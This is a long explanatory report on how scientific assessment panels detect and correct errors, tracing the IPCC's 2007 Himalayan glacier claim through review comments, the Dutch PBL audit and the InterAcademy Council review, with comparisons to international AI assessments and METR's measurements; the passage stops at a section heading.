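# How scientific assessment panels correct their mistakes, and what AI risk assessments can learn from them

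## What assessment panels do and what counts as an error

A scientific assessment panel is a group of experts whom governments or international organisations appoint to review and summarise existing research for decision-makers. It does no new research itself. These panels advise on climate change, diet and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has published assessments since 1990.

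Panels also publish mistakes. For *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010), analysts at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) looked for errors in part of the IPCC's 2007 report. They thought it unrealistic to expect a thousand-page text by hundreds of authors to contain none. The officials who use such a text mostly cannot check the research behind it, so they depend on the panel to find errors and tell them. The IPCC has had a formal procedure for this since 2011. The international AI assessments, which began in January 2025, have had much less practice.

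### Neither a research team nor a regulator

The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures at the request of the United Nations (UN) and the IPCC itself. Its report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), defines an assessment as a process in which independent experts review and synthesise the knowledge that policymakers need. A research team can defend a result from its own data, but a panel has to decide how far to believe other people's results, which creates extra ways of going wrong. The panel may repeat a mistake in its source, or misread a source that was right. It may also weigh fifty sound studies badly, which is the hardest failure for outsiders to see. PBL's analysts regarded this weighing, which they called expert judgement, as part of any assessment. Since a reader cannot trace a judgement back to one source, they wanted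 the IPCC's authors to write down their reasoning so that other scientists could follow it and object.

Unlike a regulator, an assessment panel cannot make binding decisions, such as licensing a drug or setting a limit on a pollutant. The IPCC's rules describe its summaries as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral", and the UN's AI panel works under a very similar formula. A company harmed by a regulator's mistake can usually appeal. But an error in an assessment binds nobody, so usually nobody has a legal right to make the panel remove it, and correction depends on the panel's own rules or outside pressure.

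### Four kinds of body

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its member governments (194 at the time of the 2010 review) agree the scope of each report, nominate authors and elect the scientific leadership. Three Working Groups then write a volume each. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, II covers impacts and adaptation, and III covers ways of cutting emissions. A shorter Synthesis Report combines the three. The IPCC does not run models or take measurements itself. Its Sixth Assessment Report cited more than 66,000 sources, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024).

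Volunteer scientists called Lead Authors draft each chapter under Coordinating Lead Authors. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Review Editors check that the chapter's authors have dealt properly with these comments, but the Lead Authors keep the final say on content. The IPCC (2013) normally assigns two to four Review Editors to a chapter and bars them from writing or reviewing the material they oversee. The workload is heavy, with reviewers submitting some 90,000 comments on the drafts of the Fourth Assessment Report of 2007.

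Governments pay the most attention to the Summary for Policymakers, the short part of an IPCC report that they approve line by line. They only "accept" the underlying chapters, without discussing them line by line, and the cover must carry the words "but not approved in detail". Every government in the room can query a sentence in the summary, while a sentence deep in a regional chapter may have had only a handful of readers. The InterAcademy Council committee noted that even the IPCC's elaborate review does not draw critical comments on every subject.

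Two rules about sources matter for errors. The first sets a literature cut-off date, after which authors no longer consider new studies. For the Sixth Assessment Report, a journal had to accept a study roughly one to three months before the authors completed the final draft. The second lets authors use grey literature, meaning reports, working papers and data that no journal has peer-reviewed, but requires them to check its quality themselves. The IPCC allows it because much of what people know about, say, how farmers adapt to drought never reaches a journal. The false claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035 had a grey source. The need for grey literature varies by subject. The InterAcademy Council committee cited a count of 14,000 references in the Third Assessment Report, in which journal articles made up 84% of references in Working Group I, 59% in Working Group II and 36% in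 Working Group III.

National nutrition committees do similar work on diet. In the United States, an advisory committee reviews the research about every five years before two federal departments issue the Dietary Guidelines for Americans. In Britain, the Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition advises the health departments. Some committees also calculate figures from the research, such as the daily amount of a vitamin that should meet the needs of nearly all healthy people. Other researchers have disputed one such calculation, for vitamin D.

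AI has two international assessments. One is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a request by world leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for the text. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback, and no government approves the wording. The reviewers include AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The writers decide which comments to act on, and the list of contributors includes no equivalent of the IPCC's Review Editors.

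The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reflects a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. The panel's first full report is due in 2027, and the United Nations (2026) has promised shorter thematic briefs as the technology changes. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so neither assessment is a fully independent check on the other.

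An evaluation body is an organisation that tests AI models and publishes measurements of what they can do or how they behave. A prominent one is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). For its best-known measurement, METR's staff estimate how long skilled people need for each task in a set, give AI systems the same tasks, and fit a curve that predicts success from task length. They post the results on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and add new models from time to time, though they skip some releases for lack of capacity. METR produces its own data, so it is not an assessment panel. But AI assessments rely on measurements like these, and a mistake in one can end up in a panel's report even if nobody on the panel misreads anything.

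### Four things that people call a mistake

Critics and journalists use one word for faults that have little in common. Four of them need separate names:

- A wrong fact. The IPCC's 2007 report put 55% of the Netherlands below sea level; the right figure is 26%, and rivers could flood a further 29%.
- A claim stated with more confidence than its evidence allows. The same report gave "high confidence" to a warning that harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to half by 2020, on the strength of a few unpublished studies.
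- A wrong calculation. Until 3 March 2026 METR's curve-fitting included a penalty term that did not belong in the method, as its staff explain in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).
- An outdated statement. Early in 2025 it was fair to write that AI agents could reliably finish only those coding tasks that take a programmer under ten minutes; by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the figure at about half an hour.

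A wrong fact is sometimes the easiest kind of error to correct, but not always. PBL counted both the Dutch figure and the glacier claim as errors but put them in separate classes. Replacing one percentage with another corrected the Dutch figure. There was no correct number to replace the glacier claim, so someone had to assess the evidence again.

Excess confidence is harder to identify. On the scale that Working Group II mostly used in 2007, "high confidence" meant about an eight in ten chance of being right, and the IPCC's guidance reserved such numbers for findings with plenty of evidence and strong agreement among experts. The African warning did not meet that standard. The InterAcademy Council committee pointed out that the words "up to" arguably made the warning certain to be true, since even a small loss would fit, so the fault lay in the confidence label. It is debatable whether that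 counts as an error. PBL's analysts put poorly explained judgements under "comments" and left them off the list of things needing a formal correction, because the authors might have had good reasons that they never wrote down. That seems fair to the authors, but it leaves readers with a confidence label that nobody has defended or withdrawn.

A calculation can be wrong even when its inputs are correct. METR's task lengths and success records could all be right while the curve fitted to them was slightly off, and readers could not have found the error from the text alone. A checker needs the data and the code. METR publishes both, but many panels do not do so for their own calculations.

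### Why the date of the evidence matters

An avoidable error is a statement that was already wrong, or unsupported, given the information available when the authors wrote the report. An outdated statement was sound when they wrote it, but later evidence has superseded it. Wrong facts, wrong calculations and overconfident claims are normally avoidable errors. The IPCC's rules call for correcting only errors that its authors could have avoided with the information they had. PBL's analysts made the same distinction and left out of their error count anything that scientists had learned since early 2007.

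Avoidable errors and outdated statements call for different responses. After an avoidable error, a panel must publish an erratum, a notice that corrects an error in a report already issued. It must also find out whether other conclusions depend on the incorrect statement and how reviewers missed it. An outdated statement calls instead for a revision, a change of conclusion in a later edition because the evidence or the method has changed. There is good reason to leave the old text as it was, because it records the information governments had when they made their decisions.

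Confusing avoidable errors with findings that later research has overtaken does damage in both directions. If a panel issued errata for every overtaken finding, it would never finish, and critics could present ordinary scientific progress as a string of blunders. The opposite mistake is more tempting, because a panel can protect its reputation by explaining an avoidable error as a change in the science. Nobody then fixes the review process that let the error through. It matters a good deal who decides whether something was an error, since panels have an interest in saying no and their opponents in saying yes.

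A statement is not an avoidable error if a journal accepted the paper that contradicts it even one day after the cut-off date, whether or not that paper appears before the report does. This rarely matters much in climate science, where a few months seldom change a conclusion, but it may matter in AI. The United Nations panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If a panel stopped taking in new studies three months before publishing, at that pace the real figure would already be between a third and two thirds higher than the printed one on the day of release, yet the printed figure would not count as an avoidable error.

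### Five stages from entry to change

An error passes through five stages: entry, detection, judgement, disclosure and change. Entry is how the wrong statement gets into the text. The faulty Dutch sea-level figure, for example, was in a passage that PBL supplied to the IPCC. Detection is when someone notices the error, which can take years. The press reported the Dutch error in January 2010, nearly three years after the IPCC finalised the volume. At the judgement stage, someone decides whether the complaint is right and, if so, whether the statement is an avoidable error or is outdated.

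Disclosure is what the panel tells its readers. The panel can disclose a single fault in an erratum, or all of them in a correction log, which is a public, dated list of the changes made to a report or dataset after publication. The IPCC's *Errata & Citations* page works as a correction log, with errata filed under each report. The errata for the 2021 volume on physical science are dated 7 October 2025, so the IPCC was still correcting that volume four years after publishing it.

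Change covers anything the panel does differently afterwards, whether it corrects the sentence, revises the conclusion in its next edition or alters its procedures. A panel can make a change without disclosing the error, by printing a new number in its next edition. A reader who compares the two editions then can't tell whether the evidence changed or the first number was wrong from the start.

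## How a false claim about Himalayan glaciers passed review

The best-known error in the IPCC's 2007 report is in a short case study of Himalayan glaciers in Working Group II's chapter on Asia. The case study stated that these glaciers were receding faster than any others in the world. If the Earth kept warming at the current rate, it said, the likelihood of them "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was very high. The next sentence stated that "its total area" would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres, also by 2035. The case study cited one source, a 2005 report by the conservation charity WWF.

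All three statements were wrong. *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, a letter to *Science* by Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010), put the real area of the Himalayan glaciers at about 33,000 square kilometres, so even the figure for the shrunken glaciers was three times too large. To vanish by 2035, the glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast after 1999 as they had between 1960 and 1999. Himalayan rates of retreat were not exceptional either. *Himalayan glaciers are melting, mostly*, a message from Kargel (2010) to fellow glaciologists, called the passage a "paragraph comedy of errors" in an otherwise very accurate document.

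### Where the date came from

The WWF report's source was a 1999 *New Scientist* article by Fred Pearce. Pearce had spoken to Syed Iqbal Hasnain, an Indian glaciologist who chaired a working group on Himalayan glaciers for the International Commission for Snow and Ice. According to the Indian newspaper The Hindu, the article quoted Hasnain as saying that the glaciers would vanish within 40 years. Hasnain had also written a report for the Commission, which never published it. When Cogley and colleagues checked that report, they found no date for the disappearance of the glaciers and no comparison with other regions.

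So the date rested on what a scientist had told a journalist. Skeptical Science, a website that answers common arguments against climate science, quotes Pearce's later account. Pearce wrote that Hasnain never repeated the prediction in a peer-reviewed journal and came to call it "speculative". Pearce also complained that the IPCC's version covered all the glaciers in the Himalayas, which the original had not.

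The claim seems to have passed through each step without an adequate check. Hasnain was the only glacier specialist in the chain, and by his own account he was speculating. Pearce reported the view of a well-placed expert, which is normal for a magazine, but no reviewer had tested it. WWF's writers repeated the date six years later. According to The Hindu, they cited the working group's report, but according to Cogley and colleagues, they cited the magazine. Both could be true if WWF named the report but knew it only through the article. Either way, anyone who had opened the report would have noticed that the date was missing. The IPCC's authors then cited WWF, although their own rules required them to assess such sources critically.

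The sentence about total area seems to have a different origin. Cogley and colleagues concluded that it was probably miscopied from a 1996 paper by V. M. Kotlyakov. That paper projected a decline from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350, and its figures appear to cover all the world's glaciers and ice caps outside the great ice sheets. A typing error that turned 2350 into 2035 can account only for the area sentence, although people sometimes use it to explain the whole affair. The claim that the glaciers would disappear came separately, through the interview.

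The two origins also explain why the passage contradicted itself. In one sentence the glaciers would be gone by 2035, and in the next they would still cover an area larger than Portugal. Somebody had used the word "its" to join a claim about the Himalayas to a claim about the whole world. One reviewer noticed the contradiction, which a careful reader could see without knowing anything about glaciers.

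### What the reviewers wrote

The IPCC keeps every review comment together with the authors' reply, so anyone can follow what happened. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report (AR4)* web page, 1,181 expert reviewers and 41 governments sent more than 40,000 comments on Working Group II's volume of the 2007 report. Experts sent 882 comments on the first draft of the Asia chapter and 526 on the second, and governments sent another 145. Eighteen of the expert comments were about the glacier case study.

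The InterAcademy Council committee counted six experts who reviewed the first draft of the case study, none of them critically, but the IPCC's *Expert Review of First Order Draft* (2005) has six comments from five people. None of the five listed a glaciology institute as an affiliation. The most sympathetic reviewer, a physicist at an institute in Tajikistan, shared the authors' concern and added figures on glaciers in his own country. Another asked for more material from Nepal and Bhutan. The other comments were about repetition, a table and a paragraph that ended in a question. A reviewer from the India Meteorological Department suggested dropping the chapter's case studies, though not because he doubted them. The authors refused because they thought the case studies were important for demonstrating the impacts of climate change.

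The second draft drew twelve comments on the glacier section. The committee judged that two of them were relevant to the false claim, one by David Saltz on the contradiction and one by Hayley Fowler on glaciers that might be growing. That count looks too low, because at least six comments in the IPCC's *Government and Expert Review of Second Order Draft* (2006) concern the passage or its sourcing.

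| Reviewer | Comment | Authors' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Poh Poh Wong, National University of Singapore | Give retreat rates from outside Asia to show that Himalayan glaciers really are receding faster | "Revised the section" |
| David Saltz, Ben Gurion University | Delete a sentence that runs from "the" to "rate", just before the one on total area | "Appropriate editing made" |
| David Saltz | What does "its" refer to? | "Glaciers" |
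| David Saltz | Why 100,000, when the glaciers have just disappeared? | "Missed to clarify this one" |
| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Measurements suggest that the very large Karakoram glaciers in the west are expanding; four papers suggested | Could not get the papers; "will consider in the final version" |
| Clair Hanson, IPCC support staff | There is only one reference in the whole section | "More references added" |

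The line numbers in Saltz's request leave it unclear whether he wanted to delete the 2035 claim itself or only the repetitive clause at its end about the Earth getting warmer at the present rate. After the review, the authors changed "getting warmer at the present rate" to "warming at the current rate" and, in the next sentence, "will shrink" to "will likely shrink", but they left the contradiction in place. They also told Hanson that they had added references, yet WWF was still the only source for the date in the published passage.

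Fowler's comment offered the best chance of a correction. When the InterAcademy Council committee looked up the work she had pointed to, it found two peer-reviewed articles that were at the very least more cautious. Hewitt (2005) described widespread glacier expansion in the central Karakoram in the late 1990s, after decades of decline. Fowler and her co-author Archer linked the growth there to cooler summers and contrasted it with retreat in the eastern Himalayas. The IPCC authors' excuse was also weak, because one of Fowler's four suggestions, a 2004 paper she wrote with Archer, seems to have been in the reference list of the IPCC's second draft already, with Archer's name misspelt.

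Even so, none of these reviewers wrote that 2035 was impossible. If the authors had dealt with every comment properly, they would have resolved the contradiction and made an exception for the Karakoram, but they might still have kept the date for the rest of the range.

The Government of India came closest to catching the error, but it was commenting on the draft Summary for Policymakers rather than the chapter. The Hindu quotes a milder sentence from that draft, which said that at current warming rates the glaciers "could decay at very rapid rates" and shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the 2030s. India's reviewers called this "a very drastic conclusion" and asked the authors to supply a reference or delete it. The authors replied that they had removed the boxes and cut the text to around 8 to 10 lines per sector or region. The sentence disappeared from the summary, apparently as part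 of this general shortening, but the stronger version stayed in the chapter, where neither the Indian government nor any Indian expert had queried it. The newspaper concluded that India's reviewers had read the 20-page summary and not the main report, which is plausible, although different people may have read each.

### The rules on grey literature

WWF's report was grey literature. According to the InterAcademy Council committee, the IPCC's rules let authors use such sources where no peer-reviewed work was available. Besides checking a source's quality, authors had to give a copy to the Working Group's Co-chairs and the IPCC Secretariat, so that reviewers could ask to see it. They also had to state in the reference list that the source had not been peer-reviewed.

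The authors broke the condition about peer-reviewed work, since Hewitt's article was in print and a reviewer had named it. They evidently did not assess the WWF report with any care either. The committee searched all three volumes of the 2007 report and found few sources labelled as unpublished or not peer-reviewed. For example, the reference list in the second draft of the Asia chapter includes a BBC News story and an item from the Environment News Service, with subject tags such as "Asia, social-economic" but no label showing that they weren't peer-reviewed.

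Michael Brady of the Canadian Forest Service had already warned the authors about their sources in his comments on the first draft. He objected to grey sources and named the Environment News Service item. He also thought that some sources, including a 1994 report by the Asian Development Bank, were probably second-hand and did not contain the original finding, which was also the problem with the WWF report. According to the IPCC's file, the authors replied that they would avoid grey literature from before 1995 and collect copies of any they cited. Both sources Brady named were still in the second draft.

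A ban on grey literature would have kept out the WWF report, but it would also have excluded sources with the correct figures. Cogley and colleagues argued in their letter that concentrating on peer-reviewed work would have prevented the errors, but they took the true area of the Himalayan glaciers from a university institute's occasional paper, and Kotlyakov's correct date of 2350 was in a series of technical documents. A ban would have had little effect on the physical science volume, which relies mostly on journal articles, but the other two volumes would have lost much of their evidence on particular places and industries.

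Working Group I could also have supplied a better source. Its 2007 volume had a 45-page chapter on glaciers, snow and ice, and one of that chapter's authors, Georg Kaser, later co-signed the letter to *Science*. The climate scientists who write the blog RealClimate (2010) thought that one chapter's writers had failed to use the proper IPCC projections from their colleagues, and that deleting two sentences would fix the error. That is a reasonable description of the damage, but it does not explain why nobody had sent those two sentences to Working Group I.

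### Rules or enforcement

The InterAcademy Council committee concluded that the problem was mostly enforcement. It found that the procedure for using grey literature was adequate but not always followed. It also blamed the authors for not carefully considering thoughtful review comments, and the Review Editors for not making sure that they did.

Each comments file opened with a reminder that substantive comments "require full and proper consideration", and authors were to return the completed file only when the Review Editors were satisfied with it. The Asia authors' file still contains the reply "Missed to clarify this one", in which they admitted they had not done the work, and the reply "will consider in the final version", a promise that somebody needed to follow up. In August 2006 the Technical Support Unit, the small staff that ran Working Group II's review, had complained that the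 Asia authors "haven't properly paid attention to the review comments". The authors answered, "Hopefully addressed this time".

The review process worked elsewhere in the same volume. The IPCC's *Sign-off letters from Review Editors* (2008) includes a list of unresolved points from Andrew Watkinson, a Review Editor for the first chapter. He asked whether authors had made the changes they had marked "will do", wanted reasons for rejected references, and pointed out that Lake Baikal is not in Europe. The chapter's authors answered him point by point in January 2007. An editor who read the Asia chapter's file the same way would have flagged Fowler's comment.

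But the rules allowed Review Editors to do much less than Watkinson did. They had to answer yes or no to three statements: that the review had followed the proper process, that the final draft confirmed this, and that the chapter reflected scientific controversies. Comments were optional unless an answer was no. Wolfgang Cramer, a Review Editor for the volume's Technical Summary, apologised for missing the deadline, saying he had been "simply overwhelmed by the mass of review comments". The files also did not separate serious comments from trivial ones. Saltz's remark about the contradiction came directly before his request to remove a "the". On the first draft's section about adaptation, the authors answered 79 of 80 consecutive comments with "Modify the text", so an editor could not learn from those replies what had changed.

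The first failure was therefore in enforcement, but the workload and the form made that failure likely. Proper handling of the comments would have removed the contradiction but might have left the false date. Only someone who opened the WWF report and looked up its source could have caught the date, and the grey-literature rules left that check to the authors who had chosen to cite the report.

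## How outsiders found the errors and how the IPCC answered

The 2035 date stayed in print for almost three years. One IPCC author says he warned colleagues about it before publication, but the panel disowned the date only after an Indian minister, four scientists and several journalists had publicly challenged the panel's account of the glaciers.

### From publication to the statement of regret

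Pallava Bagla, an Indian journalist who helped to break the story, gave the order of the press reports to Brainard (2010), in *Q&A*, an interview for the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The main events were these:

- Late 2006: Georg Kaser, a glaciologist who co-wrote the physical science volume, warned colleagues about the date. His account comes from Hood (2010), in *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast*, a report for the news agency AFP.
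- April 2007: The IPCC published Working Group II's volume.
- 9 November 2009: India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, presented a paper by V. K. Raina, a retired senior official of the Geological Survey of India. On Indian television the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, called it "voodoo science".
- 13 November 2009: *Science* ran Bagla's news story about the paper.
- 5 December 2009: The BBC ran a story that Bagla thought possibly finished off the IPCC's claim.
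- 17 January 2010: The *Sunday Times* reported that the date went back through WWF to a magazine interview.
- 20 January 2010: The IPCC's leaders published a statement of regret. On the same day *Science* put the letter by Cogley, Kargel, Kaser and a fourth author online.

The error therefore stood for about 33 months. The panel responded 72 days after Raina's paper, 46 days after the BBC's story and three days after the *Sunday Times* report.

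It is debatable which of these is the fair measure. Raina did not set out to check the IPCC's date. According to The Times (2010), the paper did not mention it, and Raina told The Hindu (2010) that he had not read the IPCC's report. But Ramesh challenged the panel directly when he presented the paper, saying that its "doomsday prediction" was not correct. The Independent's *India's environment minister under fire over glaciers* (2009) printed the 2035 date alongside his remarks.

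Pachauri told The Times that nobody had told him about the error before the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009, and he denied keeping quiet to avoid embarrassment there. But Bagla said he had asked Pachauri about it in November, and that Pachauri had replied, "I don't have anything to add on glaciers." Even by Pachauri's account, he knew in November that a government disputed the IPCC's picture of the glaciers, and he could have asked someone to look up the passage and its one cited source.

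### Why the chair dismissed the challenge

Pachauri had some reason to reject the Indian paper, Raina's *Himalayan glaciers* (2009), which argued that it was premature to blame global warming for an abnormal retreat of the glaciers. In *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, Cogley and his co-authors also called its suggestion that the glaciers are responding to the climate of as long as 15,000 years ago "no-less mistaken" than the IPCC's passage.

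The Independent quoted Pachauri as calling the research "unsubstantiated" and Ramesh's support for it "arrogant". Pachauri added that satellite pictures made it clear what was happening in the Himalayas. The pictures did show glaciers shrinking, but that did not support the claim that they would be gone by 2035. The paper was poor, but it had led Ramesh, its sponsor, to a correct objection, and Pachauri responded to the paper instead of the objection.

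### Who had noticed earlier

The IPCC's leaders wrote in January 2010 that the problem had "recently come to our attention", but Kaser's account suggests that people inside the organisation had heard of it three years earlier. He told AFP that the number was "as wrong as can be wrong" and that he had pointed this out months before publication. No other source confirms the warning, and it is unclear who received it. Kaser thought that the Asia chapter's authors knew nothing about glaciology. He also blamed his own field, because glaciologists had focused on the physical science volume and overlooked the one on impacts.

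Yale Climate Connections (2010), a climate news site, found that the Government of Japan had also questioned how probable the melting was, in two comments on the second draft. The IPCC authors replied that they had made appropriate revisions, but they left the sentence about the glaciers disappearing as confident as before.

Bagla had heard "murmurs" from Indian glaciologists since 2007, especially at the Wadia Institute of Himalayan Geology, but thought none of them had the courage to question a body of 2,500 specialists. Syed Iqbal Hasnain, whose interview was the source of the date, told reporters he had noticed the mistake ten years earlier. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035*, he denied giving such a date and had not asked for a correction because the article was not in a scientific journal. Many climate scientists also missed the claim. RealClimate's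 writers did not come across it until December 2009, although the Indian press had repeated it.

### How the scientists traced the claim

John Nielsen-Gammon, the state climatologist of Texas, told Cogley about the errors, according to the Associated Press article *UN climate report riddled with errors on glaciers* (2010). Cogley then traced the citations back and asked Kaser for Hasnain's unpublished report, which Kaser apparently scanned and put online in late November 2009.

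Bidisha Banerjee and George Collins, writing for Yale Climate Connections, compared the IPCC's passage with an April 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* and found nearly the same wording, including the change from 2350 to 2035. The IPCC's table of retreating glaciers also matched the magazine's. Both listed the Pindari glacier as retreating 135 metres a year, because someone had divided 2,840 metres by 21 years instead of 121. The WWF report gave the correct figure, about 23 metres. The IPCC's authors therefore probably copied the passage from the magazine. Banerjee and Collins speculated that the WWF citation was added later, when a reviewer asked for more references.

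### What the IPCC admitted

The leaders of the IPCC (2010) opened their one-page statement with a passage from the Synthesis Report about mountain water supplies. The passage did not contain the date, and they called it "robust". They then acknowledged that a paragraph in the 938-page volume on impacts relied on "poorly substantiated estimates", and they regretted that the panel's procedures had been poorly applied.

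The statement did not mention 2035 or give a better estimate. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) relied on Christopher Field, the new co-chair of Working Group II, to confirm which claim the panel meant. "Poorly substantiated" was also a weaker admission than the facts required, because a poorly substantiated estimate may still be right, and Cogley and his co-authors had written that this one "is wrong".

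According to a footnote in the statement, part of the Asia chapter's paragraph also appeared in the volume's Technical Summary. The error never reached either Summary for Policymakers. In February 2010 readers could still download the faulty section without any warning. Over the following months, the panel opened web pages for errata to the 2007 report.

### The other accusations

After the glacier story broke, critics and journalists checked the rest of the 2007 report. Of the four best-known accusations that followed, one revealed a false statement, one a badly sourced claim and one a poor choice of citation. The fourth remained in dispute.

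The false statement gave the share of the Netherlands below sea level, a figure that PBL, the Dutch environment agency, had itself supplied. Its director, Maarten Hajer, said staff had mistakenly merged two figures when they condensed a long report into a short one, according to a news report reposted by Wild Singapore News (2010). PBL accepted the blame, and the IPCC had published an erratum by late June 2010.

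The warning that harvests in some African countries could fall by up to half by 2020 was badly sourced. PBL's analysts traced it to a 2001 document that they could not find. The evidence concerned cereals in Morocco in dry years, and the chapter did not explain why this should represent rain-fed farming in several countries. The figure also entered the chapter after the last round of review, so no reviewer could object. The warning still reached the Summary for Policymakers of the Synthesis Report, the IPCC's most prominent text. This looks like a worse failure of procedure than the glacier date, which reviewers saw and which never reached that summary.

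The IPCC warned that a small drop in rainfall could drastically affect as much as 40% of the Amazon rainforest, citing a report on forest fires by WWF and the conservation union IUCN. PBL noted that this report had been peer reviewed, but thought the IPCC should have cited more relevant journal articles by Cox and colleagues from 2000 and 2004. PBL recorded a minor comment on the citation and did not dispute the claim.

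The accusation about disaster losses is harder to settle. PBL consulted Roger Pielke Jr., a professor of environmental policy at the University of Colorado and a critic of the panel, about how the IPCC had presented hurricane losses in North America. PBL listed no error there, and Pielke disagreed in *Dutch IPCC Report Generally Useful, But Botches US Hurricanes* (2010). None of the 32 summary statements PBL audited was about hurricane losses, so the audit's overall verdict doesn't resolve the disagreement.

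### How the Dutch audit worked

The Dutch Parliament asked for an investigation on 28 January 2010, eight days after the IPCC's statement, and PBL published its results on 5 July. PBL's staff, who were policy analysts and not specialists in climate impacts, checked whether each summary conclusion followed from the underlying text and sources. They did not try to repeat the assessment.

They chose a table in the Synthesis Report's Summary for Policymakers that lists 32 projected impacts, four for each of eight regions. For each region, they started with the chapter's executive summary and followed the statements through the Technical Summary to the final table, checking whether the wording or stated confidence had changed. They also traced the statements back to the chapter text, often to the publications it cited, and in a few cases to the sources behind those publications.

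PBL also opened a website where people could report errors. Of the 40 submissions it received in a month, only five concerned the regional chapters, and PBL used two of them. The IPCC's authors answered questions and commented on drafts, and a committee of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervised the work.

The analysts sorted faults into nine classes. Two were errors, which required an erratum or a fresh assessment: wrong statements and wrong references. The other seven were "comments":

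- blaming climate change for an impact without enough support
- generalising from too few cases
- not explaining an expert judgement
- giving inconsistent messages in different parts of the report
- citing a source that nobody could find
- relying on grey literature when good journal articles existed
- adding a claim too late for review

IPCC authors largely agreed with PBL on what counted as an error, but disagreed with some of its comments. PBL called a fault major if it significantly changed a statement about food, water, ecosystems, coasts or health.

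Of the 32 conclusions, 24 drew neither an error nor a comment. Seven drew comments, three of them major. The remaining one contained a minor error, about water stress in Africa. In the chapters and summaries as a whole, PBL found four wrong references and seven wrong statements that nobody had yet reported to the public:

| Subject | What the IPCC printed | PBL's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Anchovy fisheries off Africa | Extreme wind and turbulence could cut productivity by 50–60% | Extreme wind and turbulence could become 50–60% less frequent |
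| Africans facing more water stress by 2020 | 75–250 million | 90–220 million |
| Africans facing more water stress by the 2050s | 350–600 million | 350–490 million |
| Warming in Australia and New Zealand since 1950 | 0.3–0.7 °C | 0.4–0.7 °C |
| Change in European legume yields by 2050 (sunflower and tuber figures also wrong) | −30% to +5% | −14% to +1% |
| Latin American hurricanes | Frequency and intensity of hurricanes | Frequency and intensity of intense hurricanes |
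| Latin Americans in water-stressed areas | Figures described as net increases | Figures are total numbers as well as net increases due to climate change |

Besides the glacier and Dutch figures, PBL rated only the anchovy error as major. The IPCC had misread a projected fall in windy conditions as a fall in fish production. For the 2020 water-stress figure, it had added up the ranges for separate parts of Africa, which made the total range too wide. The scientist behind the original study had recently noticed this and recalculated, and PBL pointed out that the published paper lacked the details needed to calculate the total correctly.

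PBL concluded that the main findings stood because only one error had reached the summaries, and it changed a range but not the message. PBL's comments mostly concerned missing explanations, many of which the IPCC's authors could supply when asked. PBL also saw ample observations of climate change already affecting nature, and it assumed that the physical science volume's conclusions were correct.

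That reasoning does not show that the whole report is sound. PBL did not check every statement in the eight chapters, let alone the other volumes. It was also not a complete outsider, since it had supplied the Dutch error and hosted the IPCC's Working Group III during two assessments.

The analysts also found that the summary table consisted almost entirely of harmful effects, a slant that their error count did not capture. For example, the chapter on Australia and New Zealand listed six key risks and four key benefits, but the table included only one of the benefits. Martin Parry, who had co-chaired Working Group II, explained that the authors had picked the impacts that mattered most for policy. PBL thought it reasonable to concentrate on risks, but wanted the IPCC to tell readers that it had done so.

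Readers interpreted the audit differently. Schiermeier (2010) reported in *Nature* that it supported the IPCC's key warnings, and the IPCC also welcomed it as confirmation, according to IISD (2010), an environmental policy institute. Pielke considered the report considerably harsher than PBL's own press release. Both readings are defensible, because the audit upheld most of the summary conclusions but found faults in the sourcing and review behind some of them.

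### Critics, colleagues and auditors

Hostile critics were better at forcing an answer than at finding the faults. The panel had not answered in the 69 days between Raina's paper and the *Sunday Times* story, but it answered three days after the story. The Associated Press noted that scientists, including an IPCC author, had found the glacier errors, and that sceptics had not. Hostility also gave Pachauri an excuse to treat a factual question as an attack on climate science.

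Friendly experts were far more precise. Cogley and his colleagues could say which sentence was wrong and what the true area was, and Kargel, who described himself as a reader and user of the report, wrote that he had "helped to force a correction". But these corrections depended on the right expert happening to read the right page and then persisting. Kaser had warned the panel privately, and nothing changed. A letter he co-signed was published on the day the panel conceded. PBL recommended a permanent public website for reporting errors, which would at least have recorded a warning like his.

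A systematic audit covers passages that nobody is campaigning for or against, such as the one about anchovies. But it is slow, and policy analysts can more easily spot a mismatch between a text and its source than a mistake in the source itself. The glacier passage would have been a good test of this method. Part of it was in a box of the Technical Summary that PBL's analysts routinely checked. The WWF report did contain the 2035 date, so an analyst comparing the two texts would have passed the first sentence, perhaps with a comment about grey literature. But the figure of 500,000 square kilometres in the next sentence was not in the WWF report, and an analyst who noticed that would have had good reason to call a glaciologist.

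## The InterAcademy Council review and what the IPCC adopted

While PBL's analysts were tracing statements through the 2007 report, another outside body, the InterAcademy Council, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, and Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, had requested the review in March 2010. The council's committee had about four months to write its report, which was due on 30 August so that governments could discuss it at their October meeting in Busan, South Korea.

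### What the committee examined

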